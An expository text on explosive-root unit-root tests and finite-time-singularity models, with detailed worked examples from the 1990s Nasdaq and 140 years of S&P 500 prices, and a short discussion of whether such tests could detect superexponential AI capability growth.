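# Explosive-root and finite-time-singularity tests, from asset bubbles to AI progress

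## Growth faster than exponential, unit roots and asset bubbles

Explosive-root tests and finite-time-singularity models are statistical tools for recognising growth that feeds on itself. Economists and physicists built them mostly for financial bubbles, in which rising prices attract buyers, who push prices higher still. The tests check whether a series has started to compound, rising by more the higher it already is. *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq* (Phillips, Wu and Yu, 2011) introduced the version that most later work builds on. It repeats one simple regression over a lengthening stretch of data. The singularity models are curves in which growth must stop by a certain date. Analysts estimate that date by fitting the curves to prices, usually with a term for ever faster oscillations (the log-periodic power law).

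Both tools can be applied to data other than share prices. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (Skrobotov, 2022) lists applications of the tests to house prices, cryptocurrencies, the art market and the Yugoslav hyperinflation. AI is a natural candidate too, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and this feedback could accelerate progress. This section gives the background on growth curves, unit roots and bubbles needed to assess whether AI capabilities are growing faster than exponentially, and whether either tool could show it while the data are still few and noisy.

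### Four kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every period, and superexponentially when that percentage rises over time. The four series below all start at 2 and reach 2.5 after one step, but differ after that.

| Growth | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Double-exponential | 2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 16.4 |
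| Hyperbolic | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10 | infinite |
| Power law with a finite end level | 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 16.6, with infinite slope |

The exponential series grows by 25% each step and can do so indefinitely. In the double-exponential series, the logarithm grows exponentially, by 32% per step, so the series' percentage gains rise from 25% to 34%, 48%, 67% and 98%. The series still has a finite value at every date, about 40 at step 6 and far more later.

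The hyperbolic series is 10 divided by the number of steps left before step 5. It equals 10 with one step left and 100 with a tenth of a step left, and it has no finite value at step 5. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity and the time at which it occurs the critical time. The last series also has a critical time at step 5, but its singularity is milder because the level stays finite. Its logarithm falls short of a final value by an amount proportional to the square root of the time left. The level therefore reaches 16.6 at step 5, while its growth rate increases without limit. The growth rate is 47% per step with one step left and 473% per step with a hundredth of a step left. Log-periodic fits of share prices normally use this kind of curve, in which the level stays finite.

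Up to step 2 the four rows differ by at most about 7%, so measurement errors of 10% would hide the difference between steady growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. At step 3 the double-exponential and hyperbolic rows still match to one decimal place.

A quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date if its doubling time shrinks fast enough. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population of two that initially grows at 2% a year, with a growth rate that doubles whenever the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the next 17.33, the one after that 8.66, and infinitely many doublings fit into 69.3 years. A real population can't become infinite, so some other process must take over by that date.

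*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) classifies growth by how its speed depends on the current level, A. Speed proportional to A gives exponential growth. Speed proportional to A raised to any power above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, and therefore a singularity. Speed proportional to A × log(A) falls in the narrow gap between these cases and gives double-exponential growth. A growth rule leads to a singularity if and only if the times taken by each small gain, from the present level to infinity, add up to a finite total. Rising growth rates alone therefore don't establish that there will be a singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), which grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

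Whether growth can reach a singularity also depends on whether time is continuous or moves in steps. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou re-examined price records from seven countries, including Germany in 1920–23 and Hungary in 1945–46, to which earlier researchers had fitted double exponentials. They argued that the double exponential was only a stepwise approximation of a curve that becomes infinite at a finite critical time. In continuous time, the doubling time can shrink to zero. When time moves in steps, it cannot fall below the length of one step, and growth becomes a double exponential that continues indefinitely. The two curves are practically indistinguishable until about one step before the critical time. Ord starts from the same mathematics but reaches the opposite conclusion for AI. Because each round of research and training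 takes some minimum time, he expects superexponential growth without a singularity to be the normal case.

### Unit roots, explosive roots and drift

Explosive-root tests rest on a simpler description of a series, the autoregression:

y(t) = μ + ρ · y(t−1) + error

Each value in the series is a constant μ, plus ρ times the previous value, plus a random shock. If μ is zero and a single shock of size 1 hits the series, ρ determines how much of the shock remains later. With ρ = 0.9, the shock shrinks by a tenth each period, and about 0.35 is left after ten periods. With ρ = 1, the whole shock remains permanently. Such a series is a random walk and has a unit root. With ρ = 1.05, the shock grows to 1.6 after ten periods and 11.5 after fifty, and the root is explosive. Econometricians usually model a bubble as mildly explosive, with a ρ above 1 that moves closer to 1 as the sample gets longer.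 For example, the formula ρ = 1 + T^(−0.6) gives 1.063 for a sample of T = 100 observations and 1.016 for 1,000.

The null hypothesis, the default assumption that the data have to overturn, is that ρ = 1. The analyst regresses each change in the series on the previous level and divides the estimated slope, which equals ρ − 1, by its standard error. The result is the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) statistic, and only large positive values count as evidence of an explosive root. The critical value is the threshold that the statistic exceeds in no more than, say, 5% of series for which the null hypothesis is true, and these cases are false positives.

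The constant μ gives a random walk drift, a steady push in one direction, and the critical value of the ADF test depends on how strong that drift is. Over 400 periods, shocks of typical size 1 carry a random walk about 20 units from where it began. A drift of 0.01 per period adds only 4 units, while a drift of 0.2 adds 80 and dominates. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2014), in *Specification Sensitivity in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Explosive Behaviour*, showed that the 5% critical value is near −0.07 when the random wandering dominates. When the drift dominates, the statistic follows the standard normal distribution and the critical value is 1.64. Applying the −0.07 threshold to strongly drifting series with no explosive root would flag more than half of them as explosive. This matters for AI capability series, which have strong steady trends.

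Phillips and colleagues recommend including a constant but no time trend in the regression. Without the constant, drift can be mistaken for explosiveness. In the process that generates the data, however, they consider a constant unrealistic once ρ exceeds 1, because its effect then compounds. A constant of μ = 1 adds 50 over fifty periods if ρ = 1, but 209 if ρ = 1.05, and few economic series rise so smoothly and steeply.

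### Levels and logarithms

If an index grows by 5% each period, from 100 to 105 to 110.25, each value is 1.05 times the one before, so ρ is 1.05 in levels and the index is explosive. Its natural logarithm rises by 0.049 each period, from 4.605 to 4.654 to 4.703, so in logs ρ is 1 and μ is 0.049, which is a unit root with drift. A savings account with a fixed interest rate also has an explosive root in levels, so such a root is not enough to identify a bubble.

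An explosive root in logs is a much stronger finding. If each logarithm is 1.05 times the last, the series itself grows double-exponentially. Anyone who wants to detect superexponential growth therefore has to test the logarithm. (The constant in the regression is useful here as well. A switch from minutes to hours subtracts the same number from every logarithm, and μ absorbs it.)

This also means the two families of tools test for different kinds of growth. A constant ρ above 1 in logs matches the double-exponential row of the table, which has no critical time. The hyperbola and the finite-level power law would need a ρ that keeps rising as the critical time approaches.

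The choice of scale can change test results on real data. *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) reports unit root tests on income per head in 18 countries, in original units and in logs. One of them is the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is the absence of a unit root rather than the usual presence of one. For Austria, Finland and Spain, the test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level in logs but not in original units.

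### When an explosive price is evidence of a bubble

In *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, Baumann and Janischewski (2025) sorted 122 papers by how they define a bubble. The most common definition was a gap between an asset's price and the present value of the payments its owner can expect, meaning those payments discounted for waiting and risk. Economists call the expected payments and discount rates the fundamentals. Other writers define a bubble by price alone, such as Sornette and Cauwels, who define it as a period of faster-than-exponential growth that cannot last.

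Sornette and Cauwels illustrate fundamental value with a share that pays a dividend of 100, growing by 4% a year, to investors who require a return of 8%. The share is worth 100 / (0.08 − 0.04) = 2,500, and its owner earns 4% from the dividend and 4% from growth. If the share trades at 2,750, the extra 250 earns no dividend, so buyers will pay it only if they expect it to grow by the full 8% a year until they sell. Economists call this a rational bubble, in which the price equals fundamental value plus a component that buyers expect to grow at the required return.

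At first the price in this example grows by about 4.4% a year. The rate climbs as the bubble takes up more of the price, reaching 5.6% after fifty years, with a ceiling of 8%. Growth is superexponential only while the bubble's share is rising. A bubble that might burst has to grow faster while it lasts. If buyers see a 15% chance of total collapse each year, a surviving bubble must grow by 27% a year to give them an average return of 8%. The standard derivation instead uses an approximation in logs, in which the bubble component has a constant explosive root. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, put the discount factor for US shares at about 0.97, which implies a root only slightly above 1, at roughly 1.03 a year.

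An explosive price implies a bubble only if the fundamentals are not explosive themselves. Skrobotov explains that if the price has an explosive root and dividends do not, the bubble component must be its source. If both have one, the price may simply be following the dividends. A falling discount rate can also make the price explosive without a bubble. If the dividend in the example stays at 100 and its expected growth at 4%, while the required return falls from 8% by one percentage point at a time, the fundamental value rises from 2,500 to 3,333, 5,000 and 10,000, and becomes infinite when the required return reaches 4%. These values are a thousand times those in the hyperbolic row of the table.

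Explosive-root tests can mistake the adoption of a new technology for a bubble. Chen and colleagues simulated share prices with no bubble, in which dividend growth rose temporarily while the economy adopted a new technology. Prices accelerated because investors paid in advance for the future dividends. A widely used explosive-root test at the 5% level gave false positives in 93% of the samples for detrended log prices, and in all of them for the price-dividend ratio. Statisticians call this gap between the actual and stated false positive rates size distortion.

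One precaution is to test the fundamentals as well. No generally accepted model gives the fundamental value of European carbon permits, so *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) looks for explosive periods in their main price drivers at the same dates. Another precaution is not to read too much into a positive result. Because the test uses only the price series, *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) treats a positive result as the rejection of a hypothesis, not as a diagnosis.

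A negative result can also mislead, because bubbles that collapse and start again can look, over a long sample, like a series with ρ at or below 1. Evans showed this in 1991, as Skrobotov recounts.

### The question for AI

In AI data, a measure of capability replaces the price. There is no fundamental value to subtract, but spending on computing power plays a somewhat similar role, because accelerating spending can accelerate capabilities without any feedback from AI to AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents the case for such feedback, in which AI that speeds up research makes it possible to run faster, more numerous and perhaps more capable AI systems, which speed up research again. Hyperbolic growth could follow, although the same work calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Ord adds that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over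 a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a future singularity. A more modest aim is to find evidence that growth is currently superexponential.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as capability A rises. In their illustration, A grows on average at a rate proportional to A^1.39, starting at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. In the smooth version of the model, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months, which they do not offer as a forecast.

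They then ask how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see to tell this acceleration from a constant pace. Unlike a real observer, this one knows in advance the starting pace and ℓ, the amount by which each improvement would raise the logarithm of the arrival rate. The answer is approximately (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3), where z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a miss. For improvements of 10% each, ℓ is 0.037 and the formula gives about 29 improvements. These would take about eleven months and raise capability to sixteen times its starting level, in a process that reaches its singularity after seventeen months on average.

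## The Nasdaq in the 1990s and the first recursive explosive-root test

In 1988 the economists Behzad Diba and Herschel Grossman proposed a way to look for rational bubbles without measuring them. Their method relied on the fact that an explosive series stays explosive after differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. If a bubble grows by 5% a period, each change is 5% of the previous level, so the changes also grow by 5% a period. The changes in a random walk are only its shocks, which have no tendency to grow. A bubble should therefore produce price changes that never settle around a stable average. It should also move the price ever further from dividends. Diba and Grossman looked for both signs over their whole sample of share prices and found neither (recounted in Fan, 2022, *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ*).

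They used the whole sample because any bubble in the data must have existed since the first day of trading. A share price can't fall below zero, so its bubble component can't be negative. If the component ever reaches zero, its expected value next period is also zero, because any growth rate applied to zero gives zero. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of zero must be zero, so the component stays at zero and a bubble that has burst completely can never restart.

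Evans found the gap in this argument in 1991. A bubble can collapse to a small positive value instead of zero and then grow again. In *Pitfalls in Testing For Explosive Bubbles in Asset Prices*, he showed that the tests classify such bubbles as stationary, meaning that shocks fade away, even though their expected growth is always explosive.

A made-up price series illustrates the problem. It runs 100, 102, 103, 107, 110, 116, 121, 130, 138, 150, then falls to 120, 104 and 101 before recovering to 103. The table gives the results of regressing each price change on the previous price, with every sample starting at the first price.

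| Last step in the window | Price at that step | Estimated ρ | ADF statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 130 | 1.31 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 150 | 1.25 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.69 | −1.4 |
| 13 | 103 | 0.73 | −1.4 |

Over all thirteen steps, the estimated ρ is 0.73, which describes a series that returns to its average. The highest price, 150, comes just before the largest fall, and this pair of numbers affects the estimate more than the nine steps of accelerating growth do. The explosive root shows up only in a window that ends before the crash.

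Fan credits Cuñado and colleagues (2005) with the first test for a rational bubble in the Nasdaq Composite, the index of nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange. They rejected a bubble. Fan attributes this result to their method, which tested for lasting departures from fundamentals and so could miss a temporary one.

### The expanding window

Phillips, Wu and Yu got round the problem by running the regression many times, so that some of the windows end before the crash. Each run adds earlier changes in the series to the basic regression of a change on the previous level:

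y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + (ρ − 1) · y(t−1) + φ₁ · [y(t−1) − y(t−2)] + … + error

The earlier changes absorb short-run momentum that could otherwise distort the estimate of ρ. They are the "augmented" part of the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test. The analyst estimates the equation on the first 10% of the observations, then re-estimates it after adding each new observation until the end of the sample. Each window yields an ADF statistic, and the largest is called the supremum ADF, or SADF. In the made-up example, the SADF is 6.9, from the window that ends at the peak, although thirteen steps are far too few for a real test.

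Taking the maximum of many test statistics makes a high value more likely by chance, so the critical value has to be higher than for a single test. Standard statistical tables don't list it, so analysts simulate thousands of random walks as long as the real series, run the whole sequence of regressions on each, and take the value that only 5% of the maxima exceed. With negligible drift and a first window of 10%, the critical value is about 1.5, compared with −0.07 for a single ADF test.

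If the SADF exceeds this value, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the series had a unit root throughout, in favor of the alternative that it was explosive for at least part of the time. Because every window begins at the first observation, an early boom and crash stays in all the later windows and can hide a shorter bubble that follows it. The later GSADF and BSADF tests address this problem by also varying where the window starts.

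### Dating the start and the end

The same sequence of ADF statistics dates the explosive episode, which starts when the statistic first rises above its critical value and ends when it next falls below it. Skrobotov explains that Phillips and Yu added a minimum duration in 2009, so the search for an end begins only log(T) observations after the start. This prevents a single odd month from counting as a bubble. The minimum is the natural logarithm of the sample length T, or about five observations for a sample of 100 and seven for a sample of 1,000.

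The critical value used to date a bubble has to rise as the sample grows. With a fixed 5% critical value, a series without a bubble would have a 5% chance of a false positive at any given date, however much data the analyst collected. If the critical value rises without limit, that chance falls to zero. But if it rises faster than the test statistic does during a real bubble, the test will miss the bubble. In the mildly explosive model, where ρ = 1 + c/T^α, the statistic grows roughly in line with T^(1 − α/2). If α is 0.6, a sample ten times as long multiplies the statistic by about five. Any critical value that rises more slowly than this will date the start of the bubble correctly, given enough data.

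Many thresholds meet both conditions. According to *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026), the original Nasdaq paper used log(log(s))/100, where s is the number of observations so far. This gives 0.013 after 39 observations, 0.018 after 389 and only 0.026 after a million, so in practice the threshold is a constant just above zero. Phillips and Yu suggested another formula, (2/3) · log(log² T), which gives a value above 2 for a sample of 389. The theory permits both because it describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. In a real sample, the higher threshold gives the same start date or a later one.

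The end of a bubble is easier to date than its start when the collapse is sudden. In the made-up series, the test statistic takes nine steps to climb to 6.9 but only one to fall to −1.4.

### The Nasdaq result

Phillips, Wu and Yu used 389 monthly observations of the Nasdaq Composite, from February 1973 to June 2005. They tested the logarithms of inflation-adjusted prices and dividends, and their first window covered a little over three years. A single ADF test on the full sample did not detect explosive prices, which is consistent with Evans's argument. The SADF for prices was about 2.9, well above the 5% critical value of about 1.5, while the SADF for dividends gave no sign of an explosive root.

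The episode began in mid-1995. A 2009 working-paper version gives June, and Fan cites July. Fan puts the end between September 2000 and March 2001, six to twelve months after the index peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. Phillips and colleagues also tried a fixed-length rolling window, which dropped the oldest month for each new one, and found the same start but an earlier end.

The estimated root was about 1.03 a month. Because the test used log prices, this means that the bubble component of the log price, not the price itself, grows by about 3% a month. It doubles in log(2)/log(1.03) months, or about 23. If this component starts at 0.1, the price is 11% above its fundamental value. After 23 months the component is 0.2 and the price is 22% too high. The excess reaches 49% after 47 months and 123% after 70 months.

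A root of 1.03 a month is very high for a rational bubble. It compounds to 1.43 a year, whereas theory implies roughly 1.03 a year for US shares if the bubble is certain to survive. The higher rate would be rational only if buyers saw about a 28% chance each year that the bubble would vanish.

The paper's title, *When Did Exuberance Escalate Asset Values?*, alludes to *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, a speech by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Greenspan (1996) gave it on 5 December 1996, about a year and a half after the estimated start, and asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". He did not say whether American shares were overvalued, and he cited Japan as an example of a long contraction. He added that central bankers need not worry if a bubble's collapse does not harm the real economy, and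 that the sharp fall in share prices in 1987 had done little damage.

Phillips and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the 1995 date gives "empirical content" to Greenspan's remark about "irrational exuberance". The date supports the word "exuberance", in the sense that prices were already explosive when he spoke. The test has no bearing on whether the exuberance was irrational, because it is based on the theory of rational bubbles.

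### Explosive, but compared with what?

Even the finding that prices were explosive depends on the kind of random walk they are compared with. The test's critical values come from simulated random walks whose shocks have a constant typical size. When shocks become larger partway through a sample, a random walk can leave its earlier range within a few steps, which looks like acceleration. In *Tests for explosive financial bubbles in the presence of non-stationary volatility*, Harvey, Leybourne and colleagues (2016) showed that lasting shifts in volatility can raise the SADF's false positive rate far above the stated 5%.

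They proposed using a method called the wild bootstrap to correct for changes in volatility. The analyst multiplies each observed change by a separate random draw from a normal distribution, and the running total of the results forms an artificial series. This series has no explosive root, but its calm and turbulent periods fall in the same places as in the real data. The test's critical values come from many such series.

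The objection applies to the Nasdaq in particular. Fan cites Schwert's 2002 finding that the Nasdaq was unusually volatile relative to the S&P index in the second half of 1995, just when the explosive episode is supposed to begin, with a larger and more lasting rise in volatility after the middle of 1998. However, correcting for volatility makes little difference to the date. Sarkar and Wells use a test designed for persistent changes in volatility and date the episode from April 1995 to September 2000, so volatility is unlikely to explain the 1995 start.

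Sollis (2016), as reported by Skrobotov, found that the SADF also rejects too often when the drift of a random walk changes. For example, if a series grows by 1% a month for ten years and by 3% a month afterwards, its growth has sped up only once and its logarithm has a unit root in both periods, but the test may classify it as explosive.

Fan's main objection to the original study is that dividends were a poor measure of Nasdaq companies' fundamental value. In Fan's sample, 72% of all stocks and 91% of information technology stocks paid no dividend. A young company that reinvests all its earnings can be valuable because of the dividends it may pay later. Comparing prices with current dividends treats such a company as worthless, which biases the comparison towards finding a bubble. A flat dividend series is therefore weak evidence that fundamentals weren't explosive.

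### 1992, 1995 or 1998

Before the SADF, many researchers simply took 1998 to 2000 as the bubble years. Fan found only two earlier sources that discussed the disagreement over the start. In the 2005 edition of *Manias, Panics and Crashes*, Aliber and Kindleberger named two possible starts, spring 1995 and summer 1998, and linked both to foreign money that flowed into the United States after currency crises, first in Mexico and then in Asia. In a 2006 study, DeLong and Magin worked from the returns that investors could reasonably have required and put the start between April 1997 and October 1998. Cuñado and colleagues revised their own method in 2012 and, with weekly data, found evidence of a bubble only after June 1998.

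The difference matters because DeLong and Magin describe past bubbles as lasting no more than a couple of years. An episode from 1995 to 2000 would be more than twice as long, so either this bubble was unusually long or its supposed early years were not part of it.

Fan suspected that several episodes did not show up in the index. The Nasdaq Composite weights companies by market value and includes banks and manufacturers as well as software firms, so a decline in one sector can offset a boom in another. Fan therefore tested stocks individually, applying the later GSADF and BSADF methods to quarterly data on 10,704 stocks from 1983 to 2005. Fan replaced dividends with the cash a company could have paid to its shareholders after investment and borrowing. Fan counted a stock as being in a bubble only if its price was explosive and this cash flow was not explosive in the previous, current or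 any later quarter.

The results show four overlapping episodes. Technology stocks were explosive from about 1992, financial stocks from 1996 to 1998, communications stocks from 1997 to 2000, and technology stocks again from 1998 to 2000. When Fan used net income to measure fundamentals, the first technology episode disappeared, because the companies' later profits, including Intel's, were explosive too. Using net income, Fan excluded 2,855 explosive episodes in individual stocks because fundamentals justified them, compared with 687 to 910 using the other measures.

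Fan also combined the market value of the explosive stocks in each sector and tested that total. For technology, the test found explosive episodes from the last quarter of 1992 to the third quarter of 1993 and from the last quarter of 1999 to June 2000. These dates mark the peaks of the two booms more than their beginnings, since the total includes only stocks that the first round of tests had flagged.

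The stock-level results warrant caution. The data formed 11,354 series, some with as few as nine observations. If none of them had been explosive, a test at the 5% level would still have flagged about 570. Chance alone would not concentrate the positives in one sector at one time, but stocks in a sector rise and fall together, so a few hundred positives are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be.

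Correcting for volatility moves the start date by two or three months, while changing the measure of fundamentals, the data or the definition of a bubble moves it by about three years in either direction. The dating rule is fairly stable when applied to one series. Most of the disagreement is about which series to test and what to compare it with.

### What an analyst could have known in 1995

Each ADF statistic uses only the data up to its own date, so in this respect the method works in real time. An analyst who ran the regression in July 1995 would have obtained the same value for that month as Phillips, Wu and Yu did later, apart from the effect of any revisions to the inflation figures.

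It is less clear whether the analyst would have had good evidence at the time. The dating rule marks a start when the statistic passes about 0.02, but the test for an explosive episode has a critical value of about 1.5. The statistic first passed the lower threshold in mid-1995, so unless it passed both in the same month, the analyst would have seen a possible start without a significant SADF statistic. Data from later months confirmed the episode, and the rule then dated its start to 1995.

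An analyst who tests every month also has many chances to get a false positive. If the tests were independent, a 5% false positive rate at each would give a 71% chance of at least one false positive in two years. The true figure is lower because successive windows share almost all their data, but Skrobotov notes that the usual tests do not control the error rate when an analyst repeats them as new data arrive. Later monitoring methods address this problem. Phillips and Shi, for example, set the critical value from the largest statistic in simulated two-year periods, so that the 5% applies to the whole period. Astill and colleagues raise an alarm only when their statistic exceeds its highest value in an earlier training period.

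Phillips and colleagues introduced the test in a November 2007 working paper, twelve years after the 1995 start it identifies and seven years after the crash. They already knew that the Nasdaq had boomed and collapsed when they developed it, so this series can't serve as an independent trial. A better trial would fix the window, the threshold and the series first and then wait for new data.

### Whether a crash had to follow

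The SADF model does not estimate the date or probability of a crash. The Nasdaq fell 78% from its peak in March 2000 to its low in October 2002, but only after rising for more than four and a half years from the estimated start of explosive behavior. Anyone who sold at the first signal would have missed nearly all of that rise.

DeLong and Magin calculated that investors who bought in August 1995, just after the signal, and held through the crash had earned an average of 9.3% a year after inflation by November 2005, multiplying their money by about 2.5. Investors who bought at the peak waited until April 2015 for the index to return to that level. Both groups bought during the same explosive episode, and the test would have given them much the same positive result.

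## The S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010 and tests for several bubbles

The Nasdaq sample covered 32 years and contained one great boom. Longer histories contain many booms, which the SADF handles poorly because all its windows start at the first observation. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, let the window start at any date, so the regression can leave out earlier booms and crashes. They applied this generalized SADF, or GSADF, to 140 years of American share prices and found far more episodes than with the older test, including several in which shares were falling.

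### How a longer first bubble hides the second

After a bubble bursts, its collapse lowers the estimated ρ in every later SADF window. A new bubble raises the estimate again, but if it grows at the same rate as the old one and is shorter, the increase is too small to offset the earlier collapse.

*Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013), a working-paper version of the article, gives the large-sample estimate when two bubbles have the same root, 1 + c/T^α, and the first lasts longer. During the second bubble, the root estimated from all the data so far is close to 1 − c/T^α, as far below 1 as the true root is above it. With c = 1, α = 0.6 and T = 100 observations, the true root is 1.063 and the formula gives 0.937.

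If the second bubble is longer than the first, the SADF detects it, but late. In large samples, the delay equals the length of the first bubble. For example, if the first bubble lasted two years and a five-year second bubble began in January 2000, the SADF would date its start to January 2002.

Phillips and colleagues show the problem in a simulated price series of 400 months with several bubbles of the kind Evans described. The SADF for the whole series is 0.71, below even the 10% critical value of 1.19. Without the first 200 months, it rises to 1.39, above the 5% critical value of 1.30 for the shorter sample. The largest ADF statistic over all possible windows is 8.59, from a window of 45 months that covers only the main expansion. The SADF for the whole series misses this strong evidence of a bubble because all its windows begin in month 1, so none can isolate the expansion.

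One remedy is to restart the SADF after each collapse it detects. A restarted test can't detect anything until it has a minimum number of new observations. It also restarts only after a detection, so a missed bubble stays in the data and can hide the next one.

### A search over both ends of the window

The GSADF avoids restarts by trying every window. Write ADF(s, e) for the ADF statistic from a window that starts at observation s and ends at observation e, and m for the minimum window length. The search has two stages:

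BSADF(e) = the largest ADF(s, e) over all starts s from 1 to e − m + 1

GSADF = the largest BSADF(e) over all ends e from m to T

The BSADF fixes the end of the window at the date of interest and searches backward for the start that makes the data look most explosive. The GSADF is the highest BSADF value at any date. The SADF is the special case in which every window starts in the first month (s = 1). For 1,680 months and a minimum window of 36, the SADF needs 1,645 regressions and the GSADF about 1.35 million.

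The GSADF tests only whether the series was explosive at some time. To date the episodes, the analyst applies the SADF's crossing rule to the BSADF. An episode starts when the statistic first exceeds the critical value for that date and ends when the statistic next falls below the critical value. The minimum duration is now δ · log(T) observations, and the analyst chooses δ to suit the data. For 1,680 months, δ = 1 gives a minimum of about seven months, and δ = 1.6 gives about one year. When an episode ends, the search for the next start begins immediately, without a reset.

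### The null model, the critical values and the minimum window

The null hypothesis is a random walk with a drift too weak to matter:

y(t) = d · T^(−η) + y(t−1) + error, with η above 1/2

The drift per period shrinks as the sample grows, fast enough that random movements outweigh it. In the simulations d and η both equal 1, so the drift adds a total of 1 over the whole sample. Under this condition the GSADF statistic has the same large-sample distribution as for a random walk without drift. A price-dividend ratio fits the assumption reasonably well, but a series with a strong steady trend does not.

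| Minimum window as a share of the sample | SADF, 5% critical value | GSADF, 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.18 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| 0.02 (36 of 1,680 months) | 1.70 | 2.80 |

The top three rows are large-sample values, and the last comes from simulated random walks of 1,680 months. The critical values rise down the table because reducing the minimum window length adds shorter windows without removing any, so the maximum can't fall. For the same reason, the GSADF always has a higher critical value than the SADF.

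The minimum window is therefore a compromise. If it is too short, the first regressions have too few observations. If it is longer than the time before the first bubble, the analyst can't date that bubble's start. It also has to be shorter than the gap between two bubbles, or every window that ends early in the second bubble will still contain part of the first.

The working paper used a minimum window of 36 months. Skrobotov reports that Phillips and colleagues later recommended a minimum of 0.01 + 1.8/√T as a share of the sample, where T is the number of observations. This gives 19 observations for a sample of 100, 40 for 400 and about 90 for 1,680, so a longer sample has a longer minimum window that makes up a smaller share of the data. For the S&P data, the rule would delay the first testable date from the end of 1873 to the middle of 1878.

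### Power and false positives in simulations

Phillips and colleagues measured how often each test detected bubbles in 5,000 simulated price series. The bubbles followed Evans's model, with parameter values chosen to suit monthly S&P data. Once a bubble passed a certain size, it had a 15% chance of collapsing each month. The minimum window was always 40 months.

| Length of series | Detected by the SADF | Detected by the GSADF |
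|---|---|---|
| 100 months | 51% | 56% |
| 200 months | 70% | 83% |
| 400 months | 83% | 98% |

The GSADF test improves little on the SADF test in short series, which can contain only a few collapses. Even with 100 observations, both tests miss nearly half of the series with bubbles.

The team also put one or two bubbles in series of 100 observations and counted how many each dating method found. They included a cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector for comparison. It adds up the changes since an initial training period, divides the total by their typical size, and raises an alarm when the result crosses a widening boundary. The table shows the average count in series with two bubbles, leaving out series where the method found none.

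| Length of first bubble | Length of second bubble | SADF | BSADF | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.83 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.29 | 2.01 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.68 |

When the longer of two bubbles comes first, the SADF and the CUSUM detector almost always detect only one, as the theory predicts. The BSADF overcounts when there is only one bubble, finding between 1.22 and 1.26 on average, because its statistic sometimes dips below the critical value and recovers, or crosses it by chance elsewhere.

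These bubbles were large, since a root of 1.063 multiplies a price by 3.4 over twenty periods. The series started at 100 with shocks of typical size 6.8, so the bubble's growth per period was about as large as an ordinary shock at the beginning and roughly three times as large by the end.

The GSADF's false positive rate depends heavily on how the analyst chooses the number of earlier changes to include in the regression. The rate is 4% to 6% with none, close to the intended 5%, and 2% to 4% with a fixed three. A common procedure, which starts with twelve and drops those that are not statistically significant, produced false positives in 38% of random walks of 100 observations and 79% of those of 400. This procedure runs again in every window, including the very short ones, and the GSADF then uses the most extreme result. Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed number.

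### What the tests found in 140 years of prices

The data, published by the economist Robert Shiller, are monthly ratios of the inflation-adjusted S&P 500 index (with its predecessors) to its dividends, from January 1871 to December 2010. The team acknowledges that dividing by dividends does not remove the effect of a falling discount rate. They tested the ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so steady exponential growth in the ratio would count as explosive.

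Both tests rejected the unit root at the 1% level. The SADF was 3.30, against a critical value of 2.17, and the GSADF was 4.21, against 3.31. An analyst who wanted only a yes or no for the whole period would have gained nothing from the new test. The two differ in the episodes they locate. For the years since 1900, the working paper gives these:

| Episode | Dates from the BSADF | Found by the older methods? |
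|---|---|---|
| Banking panic of 1907 | September 1907 to February 1908 | No |
| Stock market crash of 1917 | August 1917 to April 1918 | No |
| Boom before the great crash | November 1928 to September 1929 | CUSUM only |
| Postwar boom | September 1954 to April 1956 | No |
| Crash of 1974 | July to December 1974 | No |
| Boom before Black Monday | March 1986 to September 1987 | No |
| Dot-com bubble | July 1995 to August 2001 | SADF (from July 1997) and CUSUM |
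| Subprime mortgage crisis | October 2008 to April 2009 | No |

The SADF found only two episodes, the dot-com bubble and the recovery from the panic of 1873, in 1879 and 1880. It detected the dot-com bubble two years later than the BSADF did, the kind of delay that earlier booms and crashes cause. When Phillips and colleagues restarted the SADF after each collapse, it also found the subprime crisis. The CUSUM detector found four episodes before 1900 but missed most of the later ones. The team attributes these misses to earlier booms and collapses, which raise the estimate of the typical change that the CUSUM divides by.

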